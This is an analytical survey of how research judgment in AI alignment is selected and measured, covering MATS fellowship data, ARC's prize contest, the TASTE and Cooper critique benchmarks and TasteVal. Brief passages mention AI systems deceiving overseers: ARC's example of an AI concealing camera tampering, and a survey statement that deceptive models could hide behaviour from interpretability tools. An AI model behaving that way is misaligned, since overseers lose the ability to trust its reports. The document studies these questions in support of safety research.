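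Perez also recommends a method from *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, for projects with several parts that must all succeed. Many people begin with the easy parts, and waste that work if a hard part turns out to be impossible. Steinhardt advises doing the parts in order of how much information they give per unit of time, from most to least.

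One way to calculate this is to assume that a failure could show up at any moment during the work, with equal chance in each minute. If a part takes time $T$ and succeeds with probability $p$, its failure rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{T}$$

and the researcher starts with the part that has the highest rate. Suppose a familiar calculation takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while an untried step takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Their failure rates are about 0.009 and 0.215 per hour, so the untried step should come first. Even if failures become clear only at the end, this order has a 35% chance of saving 12 hours, or 4.2 hours on average. The reverse order has a 10% chance of saving 2 hours, or 0.2 hours on average.

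Steinhardt also recommends quickly checking every part of a project before completing any of them. Someone who plans to prepare a large dataset and train a model on it could first download a few thousand examples and see whether they are suitable.

Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average. He acknowledges that other changes helped, so his experience doesn't show how large the benefit is. The case for the ordering also follows from the arithmetic, if the estimates are roughly right, so it doesn't depend on his testimony. The rule improves tactical judgment within a project someone has already chosen, but doesn't help them decide whether the project is worth doing.

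### How MATS selects its fellows

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. In unsigned analyses, MATS (2026) compared application data with mentors' ratings and later publications, providing rare evidence on whether an alignment programme can predict who will do well.

About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes how a language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and graded the rest. For empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the grade, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people advanced to the research streams, each led by one or more mentors, and the mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS then made about 120 offers.

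Many streams also used a test of research taste, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the results for the 393 people who took it.

| Grade on the taste test | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
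| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The test seems fairly reliable. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two parts, which implies a reliability of about 0.78 for the whole test by the Spearman–Brown formula. Test scores had almost no correlation with the language model's grades, so the test measured something that the written applications did not.

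It is unknown whether that something is research judgment. Streams that asked for the test could presumably take its results into account, so the table may show only that they did. The analyses date from May 2026, before any mentor had rated this cohort's work. Applicants flagged for misusing AI had an average score of 64, the same as those in the top grade. If organisers don't detect this misuse, they may measure an AI system's judgment instead of the applicant's.

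### Whether applications predict mentors' ratings

Ratings do exist for earlier cohorts, which took CodeSignal, a standard coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares how well the test predicted admission with how well it predicted mentors' later ratings. The second column gives the chance that a random applicant who passed the admission bar scored higher than a random one who did not, so 50% would mean no relationship.

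| Cohort | Chance that the successful applicant scored higher | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | −0.11 |
| 8 | 70% | −0.18 |
| 9 | 78% | 0.02 |

The analysis concludes that MATS should drop the coding test or give it less weight. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only admitted applicants, roughly one in ten of those with a coding score. Applicants with low scores needed other strengths to get in, and those strengths would also have impressed their mentors.

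If the test had a correlation of 0.2 with performance among all applicants, and MATS admitted the top tenth by an overall score that gave the test moderate weight, the correlation among those admitted would be only about 0.04. The three correlations in the table average about −0.09, with a margin of error of about ±0.14, so they are consistent with a true value of 0.04. The test could still be useful for screening a large pool, but it is clearly little help in predicting which MATS fellows will do best.

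MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examines how well the coding test, education and experience together predict mentors' ratings of fellows. For the later two of its three cohorts, it also includes reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. These measures explained 8% of the variation in ratings in the seventh cohort, and 34% and 26% in the later two. Some of this fit would be expected by chance, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, and the formula used about five measures for the seventh cohort and nine for each of the others. The same number of random measures would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation. After the standard adjustment for the number of measures, the figures fall to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

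The average of the adjusted figures is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.34, close to what Sackett and colleagues found for work samples and ability tests in ordinary jobs. Applications therefore seem to help predict how mentors will rate a fellow, but not well enough to rank good applicants with confidence.

The ratings may also be a poor measure of research judgment. Mentors score domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, but don't separately score how well fellows choose problems. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60–69% of the variation in the four scores, compared with 25% if they were unrelated. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. Some fellows may really be better at everything, but one mentor's ratings can't distinguish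 that from a halo effect.

The fellows' research plans come closer to testing strategic judgment. According to MATS, each plan has to describe a threat from AI, how the project would help reduce it, and the steps involved. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared reviewers' grades for these plans with mentors' ratings in three cohorts and found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The grades' correlations with whether a fellow later published were 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04.

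Low correlations would be unsurprising if the graders were as inconsistent as reviewers of grant proposals. The plans might also reflect an ability that mentors don't reward and that doesn't lead to papers. Without a better measure of good judgment, MATS can't tell whether the plan grades, the mentors' ratings or neither should guide its choices.

Publications are easier to count but also hard to predict. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* built formulas that scored a fellow who published above one who didn't about 72–78% of the time. It tested each formula on the people used to build it, in one case only 21, so the formulas would almost certainly do worse on new applicants. In the two latest cohorts, the best predictor was the reviewers' score for a person's existing publication record. This may show that people who were already productive continue to be,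 whether or not they choose good problems.

### What MATS fellows did afterwards

By the time MATS called for summer 2026 applications, it had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. MATS reports that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded an active AI safety startup.

Such figures can depend heavily on who answers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), which reported an earlier survey, found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but the 72 respondents were only 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. The share among all alumni would be about 36% if none of the others worked on alignment, and about 90% if all of them did. The true share is probably well inside that range, but 78% may be too high because people who stayed in the field had more reason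 to reply.

Even a complete count would not show what the programme had caused. MATS reports that when summer 2023 fellows were asked what they might have done without it, half chose independent research, 46% independent study and 41% a job at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). Many were evidently heading towards research already, and MATS had picked them because they looked promising.

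Selection continues during the programme. Some fellows stay for an extension after the main phase. According to publication records, 31 of the 33 fellows in the sixth cohort's extension later published, compared with 26 of the 42 who did only the main phase. The extension gave fellows more time to finish papers, but the projects of those who stayed may also have been going better.

In a 2025 MATS survey of alumni, 32 people said better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 cited a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Only the first is a form of learning, and it combines research judgment with skills such as programming. MATS reported that in its 2024 survey, 10% of alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8% thought it had made a publication much better.

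MATS could get better evidence by choosing at random among applicants near the cutoff and following both those it accepted and those it turned down. With 60 people in each group, it could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, or about 0.3 standard deviations if it combined three cohorts of that size. The trial would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, including its contacts and prestige, so it would still need a separate test of judgment.

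### Other fellowships and courses

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to work on safety research for several months with mentors from the company. Anthropic reported in its call for 2026 applications that more than 80% of the first cohort produced papers and more than 40% later joined the company full-time. The hiring figure is some evidence of the fellows' quality, because Anthropic had months to watch them work. But Anthropic also chose the fellows, influenced their projects and decided whom to hire, so someone whose judgment differed from the company's might look weak at each stage.

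ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is an in-person course that lasts about a month. Participants work through programming exercises on neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning and model evaluations, then do a short project of their own. Its impact reports rely largely on participants' ratings of the course and their own skills, and on their career plans and jobs. Most of the exercises have known answers, so participants get good feedback on technical skill but little practice at deciding what to investigate.

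AI Safety Camp puts beginners on a research project from the start. Teams work for a few months, mostly online and part-time, usually on their leader's idea. In an outside evaluation published in 2024, Arb Research estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so, at a cost of about $12,000–30,000 for each additional researcher. Unlike a placement rate, this estimate is meant to exclude people who would have become researchers anyway, but Arb Research had no control group and relied partly on former participants' own accounts. It also counted each new researcher as a success, regardless of how well they chose research problems.

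### Refine and rationality workshops

Refine, a three-month programme at the alignment company Conjecture in 2022, aimed more directly at strategic judgment. It had five participants. Adam Shimi, who ran it, wanted to help newcomers develop conceptual research agendas radically different from existing ones. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he concluded that the programme had not met this goal and said that Conjecture had no plans for another cohort.

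Refine had five participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that this kind of training is impossible. Three months is a short time to create a research agenda, and even a good one might take years to recognise. Shimi's account is still useful because he judged the programme by its original aim. If he had judged it by the number of blog posts or by participants' satisfaction, it could have looked like a success.

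The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) has taught more general reasoning skills in multi-day workshops, which many people in the alignment community have attended. In a study published in 2015, CFAR surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year later. Participants reported improvements in areas such as well-being, personality and productivity. Short-lived enthusiasm is a less likely explanation for these results than it would be if the second survey had taken place on the workshop's last day.

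However, the study compared people only with their earlier selves. Some may have signed up when life was going unusually badly and then recovered without help, which is another case of regression to the mean. People who had spent money and several days on a workshop may also have wanted to believe it had worked. The survey asked about participants' lives and habits, so it contains little evidence about whether they became better at choosing or interpreting research.

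### Mentorship and the risk of conformity

Most alignment programmes rely on mentors because beginners would otherwise waste time on mistakes that others have already made. A mentor can also judge a plan in minutes, long before there are results. In its summer 2023 survey, MATS found that 61% of fellows attributed at least half of the programme's value to their mentor. Ma and colleagues' study of prizewinners' students gives some indirect support for relying on mentors, though better students may have sought out better mentors.

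*Two rules for good research taste* is more sceptical, arguing that taste is tacit knowledge, which people can't pass on effectively without direct experience. This is a stronger argument against teaching taste through lectures than through fellowships, where people work on a real project with a mentor's advice.

A mentor's mistakes may spread in the same way. MATS acknowledged in 2023 that fellows might defer to their mentors and fail to examine important assumptions. It tells them to "download but don't defer", which means learning a mentor's way of thinking without necessarily accepting it. Fellows write their own research plans, hear seminars from people who disagree, and share accommodation with fellows from other streams. Several have changed mentors when their interests diverged. These precautions are sensible, but MATS hasn't published a test of whether they make fellows more independent.

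The way programmes choose mentors adds to the risk. MATS asks advisors to rate prospective mentors and uses the ratings to decide whom to accept and how many fellows each may take. The mentors then select fellows and rate their work, so established opinion influences every stage.

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, based on MATS's interviews with people in the field, suggests that funders would rather have independent researchers contribute to a few promising directions than produce many speculative new agendas. This may be good advice for a beginner. It also means that employers may reward people for working within existing agendas, so job placements are weaker evidence of whether those people could recognise a better one.

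Some successful researchers recommend ignoring mentors. In a reply that Olah collected in *Research Taste Exercises*, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, while his best work was often on ideas that everybody had dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to give advice. He also suspects that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start.

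A programme could check for conformity by having fellows rate the same research proposals before and after their fellowship, and having all the mentors rate those proposals too. If fellows' ratings moved much more towards their own mentor's than towards other mentors', they would be learning one person's preferences instead of standards that experienced researchers share. Some of those preferences might be correct, so the fellows' written reasons for their ratings would matter too.

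### Open problems as a selection test

Funders can find talented people without relying on credentials or a mentor's recommendation by offering a prize for work on an open problem. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In ARC's main example, an AI system guarding a diamond might know that a thief has tampered with the camera, even though the picture looks normal to the human overseers. ARC wanted ways to train the system to reveal the tampering instead of describing what the humans would believe.

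ARC had published a series of possible solutions, each with a counterexample showing how it could fail. It looked for proposals that got past the known counterexamples, even if they didn't solve the problem. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

As a selection method, ARC's contest resembles a work sample for conceptual research. The counterexamples gave entrants quick feedback before they submitted and gave judges a clearer standard than general promise. But ARC chose the problem and decided what counted as progress, so the contest tested how well people could work on a given question without testing whether they could find one themselves. An idea that survives the known counterexamples may still fail for a reason nobody has thought of yet. To validate the contest as a test, ARC would need to follow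 winners and unsuccessful entrants for years and compare their later work.

### Looking back at grants

Funders can at least check whether the projects they chose achieved their goals. The Long-Term Future Fund gives grants for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including many to individual alignment researchers. Nuño Sempere's *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021) reviews the fund's early grants, mainly using public information.

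| Sempere's assessment | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 |
| Too little information | 6 |

Sempere had enough information to assess 17 of the 23 grants, and 11 of those did at least as well as expected. His assessments are a better record of strategic choices than a count of papers, because he compared each project with its purpose. But they were one person's opinions, formed when he already knew how the projects had turned out. If the six grants he couldn't assess had all failed, the share that met expectations would fall from 65% to 48%.

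A higher success rate would not necessarily mean the fund had better judgment either, because it could raise the rate by supporting only safe, modest projects. Like most funding records, Sempere's review also leaves out rejected proposals, so it can't show whether the fund chose well among its applicants.

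## Studies of how far alignment researchers agree on what is good work

Sempere's review of past grants depended on one person's opinions. Having several researchers judge the same work separately shows how much the verdict depends on who gives it. Conference and grant reviewers often disagree about the same work. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for similar disagreement among people who work on AI safety.

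### How TASTE measured agreement

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test AI models, but first they needed to know whether human researchers agreed with one another. They recruited ten experimental AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. A system based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate a deceptive model's attacks that existing safety tests had not covered.

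For each question, four researchers scored every proposal from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 one that a research fellow might suggest, and 5 one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each person revised their own scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for the first judgment and four for discussion.

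Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. People choosing at random would agree half the time. The table covers proposals that answered the same question and gives the number of preferences in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
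|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise to 68%, but that rise reflects both discussion and the dropping of less confident judgments. Dropping those judgments before discussion raised agreement by 6 points. Discussion alone lowered it by 4 points, a drop that could easily be chance.

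Discussion may therefore have helped researchers recognise which of their judgments to trust, without improving their judgments overall. For example, someone who discovers that a proposal relies on work they don't know might keep the same score but report less confidence. Because people could change their confidence as well as their scores, the 65 strong-confidence judgments after discussion are a different set from the 76 before it. Following the original 76 through the discussion would show whether those judgments improved.

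Baig and colleagues argue that discussion added something new, because averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave only 57% agreement. However, they used people's confidence before discussion to choose which judgments to average, so the comparison can't show whether discussion improved the scores or just improved people's sense of when to be confident.

The samples are also small. The rise from 59% to 68% has a margin of error of about 16 points, even if every comparison is treated as independent. Agreement rose for all seven researchers who gave any strong-confidence judgments after discussion, but one of them supplied 30 of the 58 such judgments that remain after excluding ties, and that person's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six supplied between two and eight each. There is also no obvious reason why separate pairs would reach opposite conclusions more often than chance,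 as the 42% in the table implies. If luck can produce that figure, it could also account for much of the apparent gain from discussion.

### What the filtered benchmark leaves out

To build the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They included pairs that answered different questions, which gave them many more to choose from. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the original 166, and this left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen preference 77% of the time.

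This figure depends on some arbitrary choices. Removing a different set of surplus pairs would have given anything from 70% to 82%. Without the four most common proposals, agreement was about 70%. But when Baig and colleagues measured agreement in a more usual way, using the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83%.

The filters use one researcher's scores and confidence, so they don't directly select pairs on which other people agreed. But Baig and colleagues justify the filters by the increase in agreement they produced in the same data, and some of that increase might not appear in a new sample. This concern gets some support from an attempt to extend the dataset, in which four of the ten researchers judged proposals for 24 more questions, this time generated from published papers, and agreed much less. Baig and colleagues left these judgments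 out because they took the low agreement as a sign of poor quality. They may be right, but leaving out data because of low agreement also makes researchers look more consistent than they are.

Filtering is reasonable for testing AI models, since a test needs answers that people can defend, but the filtered comparisons don't represent ordinary research decisions well. Of the 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question, only 19 (about 5%) met both the confidence and the score-gap requirements. In the whole dataset, 72% of scores were 2 or 3, so most proposals were close in quality. A mentor who has already rejected the weak ideas has to choose between proposals like these. The researchers' agreement on them was near chance.

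Even the clear cases mostly compare weak or middling proposals. Only 8 of the benchmark's 50 proposals got a 4 or 5 from the researcher whose preference was used as the correct answer. A two-point gap could mean that one proposal looked like typical AI output and the other like a fellow's idea. Agreement on such pairs is evidence that researchers, like conference reviewers, can recognise poor proposals, but it is not much evidence about whether they would agree on the best one.

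The preferences also come from few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers and another supplied 27, while four of the ten supplied none. People who readily report strong confidence have more influence on the benchmark, whether or not their judgment is better.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model classify the main cause of 129 disagreements.

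| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

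Misreading and the fourth, fifth and sixth causes in the list together account for 37% of the disagreements. Clearer proposals, more reading time and a short summary of earlier work would probably prevent many of these. Researchers might therefore disagree less after a week of thought than they did in a six-minute review, where agreement was near chance.

The 23% of disagreements that came from empirical expectations are about facts. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will work on larger models, someone can often run the experiment and find out who was right. These cases are well suited to tests that score people's predictions against results.

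Disagreements about how much each criterion should count are harder to settle. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple study of whether attempts to bypass a model's safety training leave detectable traces, because it was a sensible first step. Their partner thought the idea lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. Each understood the other's reasons but kept their own ranking. Both could be right about every fact and still disagree, because they wanted different things from a project. An organisation can make its reviewers more consistent by telling them how much novelty should count, but someone still has to decide the right amount.

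### How AI models did on the same proposals

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models released up to July 2026. Scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5 and averaged about 52%. If 19 people guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would typically get about 60% and the worst about 40%. The ranking is therefore mostly noise, and newer models would need much higher scores to show a clear improvement.

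Fable 5 may still have some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Like other models, it tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions were to judge mainly the quality of the idea. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

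The researchers' 77% came after discussion, while the models had no one to discuss the proposals with. Before discussion, the researchers hardly agreed about proposals for the same question, even when they were confident. It would therefore be misleading to conclude that a typical researcher would score 77% and so has much better judgment than Fable 5.

### Rating arguments instead of proposals

Researchers may agree more if they judge one argument at a time. The dataset by Cooper and colleagues contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions:

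- centrality: how important the criticised point is to the text
- strength: how successfully the critique attacks that point
- correctness: how far its claims are true
- clarity: how unambiguous it is after careful reading
- dead weight: how much of it is irrelevant
- single issue: how far it keeps to one objection
- overall quality

One text is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains the word "ought". Three raters gave it an overall score of 0.05 or less, because a report of what someone believes is just a fact about that person. Another critique is that calling all her beliefs true amounts to endorsing her moral views, and the same raters gave it 0.95 or more. They could agree about both critiques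 without settling whether moral conclusions can ever follow from facts.

Cooper and colleagues measured agreement by combining the gaps between two people's scores into one number, where 0 means identical ratings. On 209 critiques that two researchers had rated separately, the average gap was 0.139. GPT-5, the best model in the study, had an average gap of 0.208.

They also ran a more intensive test on 52 critiques. Four researchers rated all of them, and two others rated some. The raters then discussed their scores for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by between 0.081 and 0.127 on average before the discussion, and by between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. Some of the agreement after the discussion is automatic, because each person's final scores count towards the group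 average.

The discussion reduced all but a few large disagreements to a gap of 0.3 or less. The three that stayed large were about how to interpret the text, whether an imagined example was convincing, and whether the original text had already allowed for the objection. In another case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This supports the claim that people can judge arguments more consistently than conclusions, although the test didn't measure agreement on conclusions directly.

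Cooper and colleagues' raters probably agreed more than Baig and colleagues' did, but the studies used different measures, so it isn't clear by how much. One likely reason is that a critique contains most of what a rater needs to judge it, whereas judging a proposal means guessing how its experiments will turn out. Cooper and colleagues also had a detailed rubric and much more time to discuss. Many of the critiques were plainly bad, which also makes agreement easier. Raters found it harder to settle on exact strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8.

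The dataset mostly records the views of Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Some of the other raters also worked on the project, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

An alignment researcher could use the same method to examine the case for a research direction, one objection at a time. This would help identify bad arguments, but the researcher would still have to decide how much the good ones matter taken together. Two people could give every objection to an agenda the same score and still disagree about whether to pursue it. Cooper and colleagues think evaluating arguments helps people reach better conclusions, but their test covers only the evaluation.

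### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

An expanded version of the dataset, called LMCA, later became one of three benchmarks combined into a single score for AI models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the score, in which LMCA has a weight of 60%. LMCA contains 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings, and Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments.

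The other two benchmarks, each with a weight of 20%, don't depend on matching someone's ratings. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about situations in which someone can predict the AI model's choice. ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A. ACCoRD can therefore reveal some errors even when nobody knows the true probabilities. The same check would work on people, though a person's beliefs could be consistent and still all be wrong.

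A score of 0 on the index means random guessing, and 100 is the maximum. Because the human ratings in LMCA are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that an ideal judge would score only about 85 on that part. If the same judge scored 100 on the other two parts, its total would be about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). By August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, had reached 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching the limit on LMCA in about a year.

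Opus 5 scored 51% on TASTE, about as well as guessing. Judging an argument and predicting which proposal a researcher will prefer may be quite different skills. But with 92 pairs, the margin of error on a TASTE score is about 10 points, so Opus 5 might have a modest ability that the test didn't detect. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that someone good at finding flaws in arguments will also be good at choosing projects.

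### Surveys of research priorities

TASTE covers individual projects. Surveys of opinion on whole areas of research come closer to measuring strategic judgment. The largest of these by number of topics, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 responded. They rated how much each area could reduce the risk of severe harm and how much progress $10 million could bring over two years. Each area's score for promise was the product of its two average ratings.

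Research on how abilities emerge as AI models grow ranked first, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities also ranked highly. Respondents rated some areas as very important but hard to advance with that budget. These included eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of ARC's prize contest.

The exact ranking means little, because each area received only about five ratings on average. The top area's perfect score of 5 for importance came from three people, and a fourth who gave it a 2 would have dropped it out of the top five. Respondents also chose which areas to rate according to their own expertise, and many were invited because they had written important papers in those areas. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. They may know their own fields best, but they also have reasons to favor them, and the survey can't separate these two influences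 on the ratings because respondents rated different areas.

A smaller survey shows more open disagreement. CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* reports how 14 researchers and a larger group of online readers responded to statements on a scale from −5 to 5. One statement was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. Among the readers, 84% agreed, but the researchers' average response was only 0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. A researcher's view on this could strongly affect whether they think interpretability is worth working on.

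The researchers disagreed most about whether additional work should go to risks of vast suffering ahead of risks to humanity's survival. The standard deviation of their answers was 3.2, about the same as if they had been spread evenly across the whole scale. This panel was not typical of alignment researchers, since CaML works on compassion in AI and several members specialise in animal welfare or risks of suffering. Some of the disagreement came from people interpreting the statements differently. Still, disagreement about priorities is a reason to expect disagreement about which projects are good.

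Large groups of experts can reach a shared ranking of risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds. The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their ratings. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued, and rated this among the most severe of 24 risks. But experts can agree that a risk is serious without knowing which research would reduce it, and an average can hide wide disagreement among them.

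### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval does not show that alignment research is correct, because reviewers can share the same mistakes. They give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new AI model is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they provide much less evidence than they seem to, and a reviewer who believes the theory may not notice. Bowkis and colleagues think structured discussion among experts could improve judgment, but probably not by enough.

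A simple calculation shows how little agreement alone can establish. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two judges disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Whenever they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy $a$ must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{d}{2} \le a \le 1-\frac{d}{2}$$

If two judges agree on 53% of pairs, $d$ is 0.47 and their average accuracy is between 23.5% and 76.5%. If they agree on 77%, it is between 11.5% and 88.5%. Low agreement therefore proves that the judges are making many mistakes, but they could also be making many when agreement is high.

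Agreement is better evidence of accuracy if the judges' errors are independent. Two equally good judges with independent errors who agreed 77% of the time would each be right about 87% of the time, assuming they do better than chance. But there is reason to expect shared errors in TASTE. Baig and colleagues recruited all ten researchers through two organisations and told them to judge as if they were mentors in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They also asked for preferences that an experienced alignment researcher would agree with, which a person could give by knowing what the field currently likes.

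The field is also divided into groups that may have different tastes in research. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* discusses a 2025 analysis by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers concerned with AI takeover and those concerned with social aspects of AI mostly cite work from their own group. These citation patterns suggest that researchers from one group could agree with each other more than with equally capable people outside it, but they can't show whether the groups' aims conflict or which group is right.

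Si and colleagues' reviewers overrated AI-written ideas before anyone had carried them out, and they also seem to have done so because they made the same mistakes as each other. The proposals in the TASTE benchmark were AI-written too, and nobody has reported carrying out the paired proposals to see which led to better research.

Baig and colleagues reply that the hardest questions can only be assessed by human judgment, so they look for cases where people agree. This is a good reason to use agreement, particularly to detect careless work. Someone whose preferences match nobody else's is more likely to have misread the proposals or missed earlier research than to have seen something everyone else overlooked. The argument is weaker for comparing experienced researchers, who more often disagree because of different expectations or values, so a low score might mean only that a researcher has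 an unusual view.

Researchers can test whether a method of reaching agreement also improves accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying difficult judgments on problems with known answers, such as completed research that the judge hasn't seen. Organisers could apply TASTE's discussions and confidence ratings to the pairs of AI research ideas that Wen and colleagues used, where the majority vote of five experts did no better than chance. If accuracy rose along with agreement, organisers would have more reason to trust the same procedure on proposals whose value nobody can check.

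Even a good result would not settle the question for strategic judgment. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that when AI systems are trained on checkable tasks, nobody can directly measure whether the skill carries over to tasks that can't be checked. Discussion might correct an error about which method scores higher on a benchmark, for example, because one participant knows a relevant result, but it would be less likely to correct a mistaken assumption about future AI systems that all the participants share.

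## Research tasks and records that score judgment by outcomes

Several benchmarks from 2026 score research choices by their outcomes instead of by whether other researchers approve. Some use the results of running the chosen experiments, while others use a paper's citations, journal or leaderboard results. Most were built to test AI models, but two of the studies below also include human experts, and the same methods could test more people.

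### Choosing experiments without writing code

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal consists of eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data for a language model, predicting human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. They wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret, so nobody can look up a solution. Each task has a score that the participant tries to improve.

In ordinary research, a fast programmer can try more ideas and may therefore seem to have better judgment. TasteVal separates judgment from programming skill by giving every participant, human or AI, the same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8. The participant describes an experiment in words. The agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the participant decides what to do next.

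Two AI monitors keep the roles separate. One rejects descriptions so vague that the agent would have to make research decisions itself. The other rejects reports in which the agent interprets the results or suggests a next step. Each participant gets 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI processor. Participants can see their score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden set, so exploiting quirks of the visible data gains them little.

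A task that Jaffe and Sherburn designed but didn't use shows what these decisions are like. The participant picks 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from a pool of about 5 billion, to train a small model in nine languages. All nine count equally towards the score, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Equal shares would be about 55 million tokens each, so the model would train on the Zulu text more than four times. The participant has to guess whether this repetition is better than giving Zulu a smaller share, and find a small experiment to check.

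Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its baseline.

### How the compute multiplier works

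If a participant needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the expert reached in 40, the participant's compute multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores, $s$. If $C_{\text{expert}}(s)$ and $C(s)$ are the hours that the expert and the participant needed to reach it, the multiplier is

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C(s)}$$

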